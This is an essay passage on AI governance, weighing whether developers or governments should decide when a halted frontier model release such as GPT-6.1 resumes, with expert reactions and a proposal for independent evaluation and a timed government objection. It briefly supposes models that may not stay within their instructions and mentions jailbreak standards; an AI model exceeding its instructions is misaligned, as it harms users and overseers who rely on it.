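OpenAI and Anthropic both say that companies should not set the rules alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must ultimately determine them. In a later policy statement, OpenAI promised to work for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. In June, Amodei published a legislative proposal on testing frontier models, but until such laws exist, the companies decide for themselves.

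Developers have some advantages in judging when a delay should end. Their staff know the models best, can test them before anyone else, and can stop a release the same day. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 also disproves the simplest criticism, that a company will always find its own product safe enough.

A company earns money from a release but bears only part of any harm. It also chooses the tests and can keep a failed result private. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision to halt the rollout of GPT-6.1 but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices don't depend only on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes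 fail.

Carmakers and regulators broadly agree on how to test brakes, and a car that fails one test will probably fail the next. But nobody has an equally dependable test of whether an AI model will stay within its instructions. Baronchelli accepted that the published information didn't show how likely GPT-6.1 was to cause harm.

A government can bind every company in its territory, which removes the fear that a careful developer will lose to a careless one. It can also consider harms to people who aren't the companies' customers. But wide discretion is dangerous, as the Fable case showed when officials acted without an agreed standard for jailbreaks. It would also let an administration punish a company it dislikes or approve a favoured company's release too early.

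The gain-of-function review suggests a compromise: a public body judges individual cases by criteria published beforehand. For AI, independent evaluators could test the model and publish their main findings. The government would then have a fixed time to object, and the developer could challenge its reasons in court. If the government missed the deadline, the developer's decision would stand. That default is reasonable for a hosted model, which the developer can still withdraw. It would be reckless for published weights, because one late official could make an irreversible release lawful. A developer that wants to publish weights should therefore have to wait for the government's answer.
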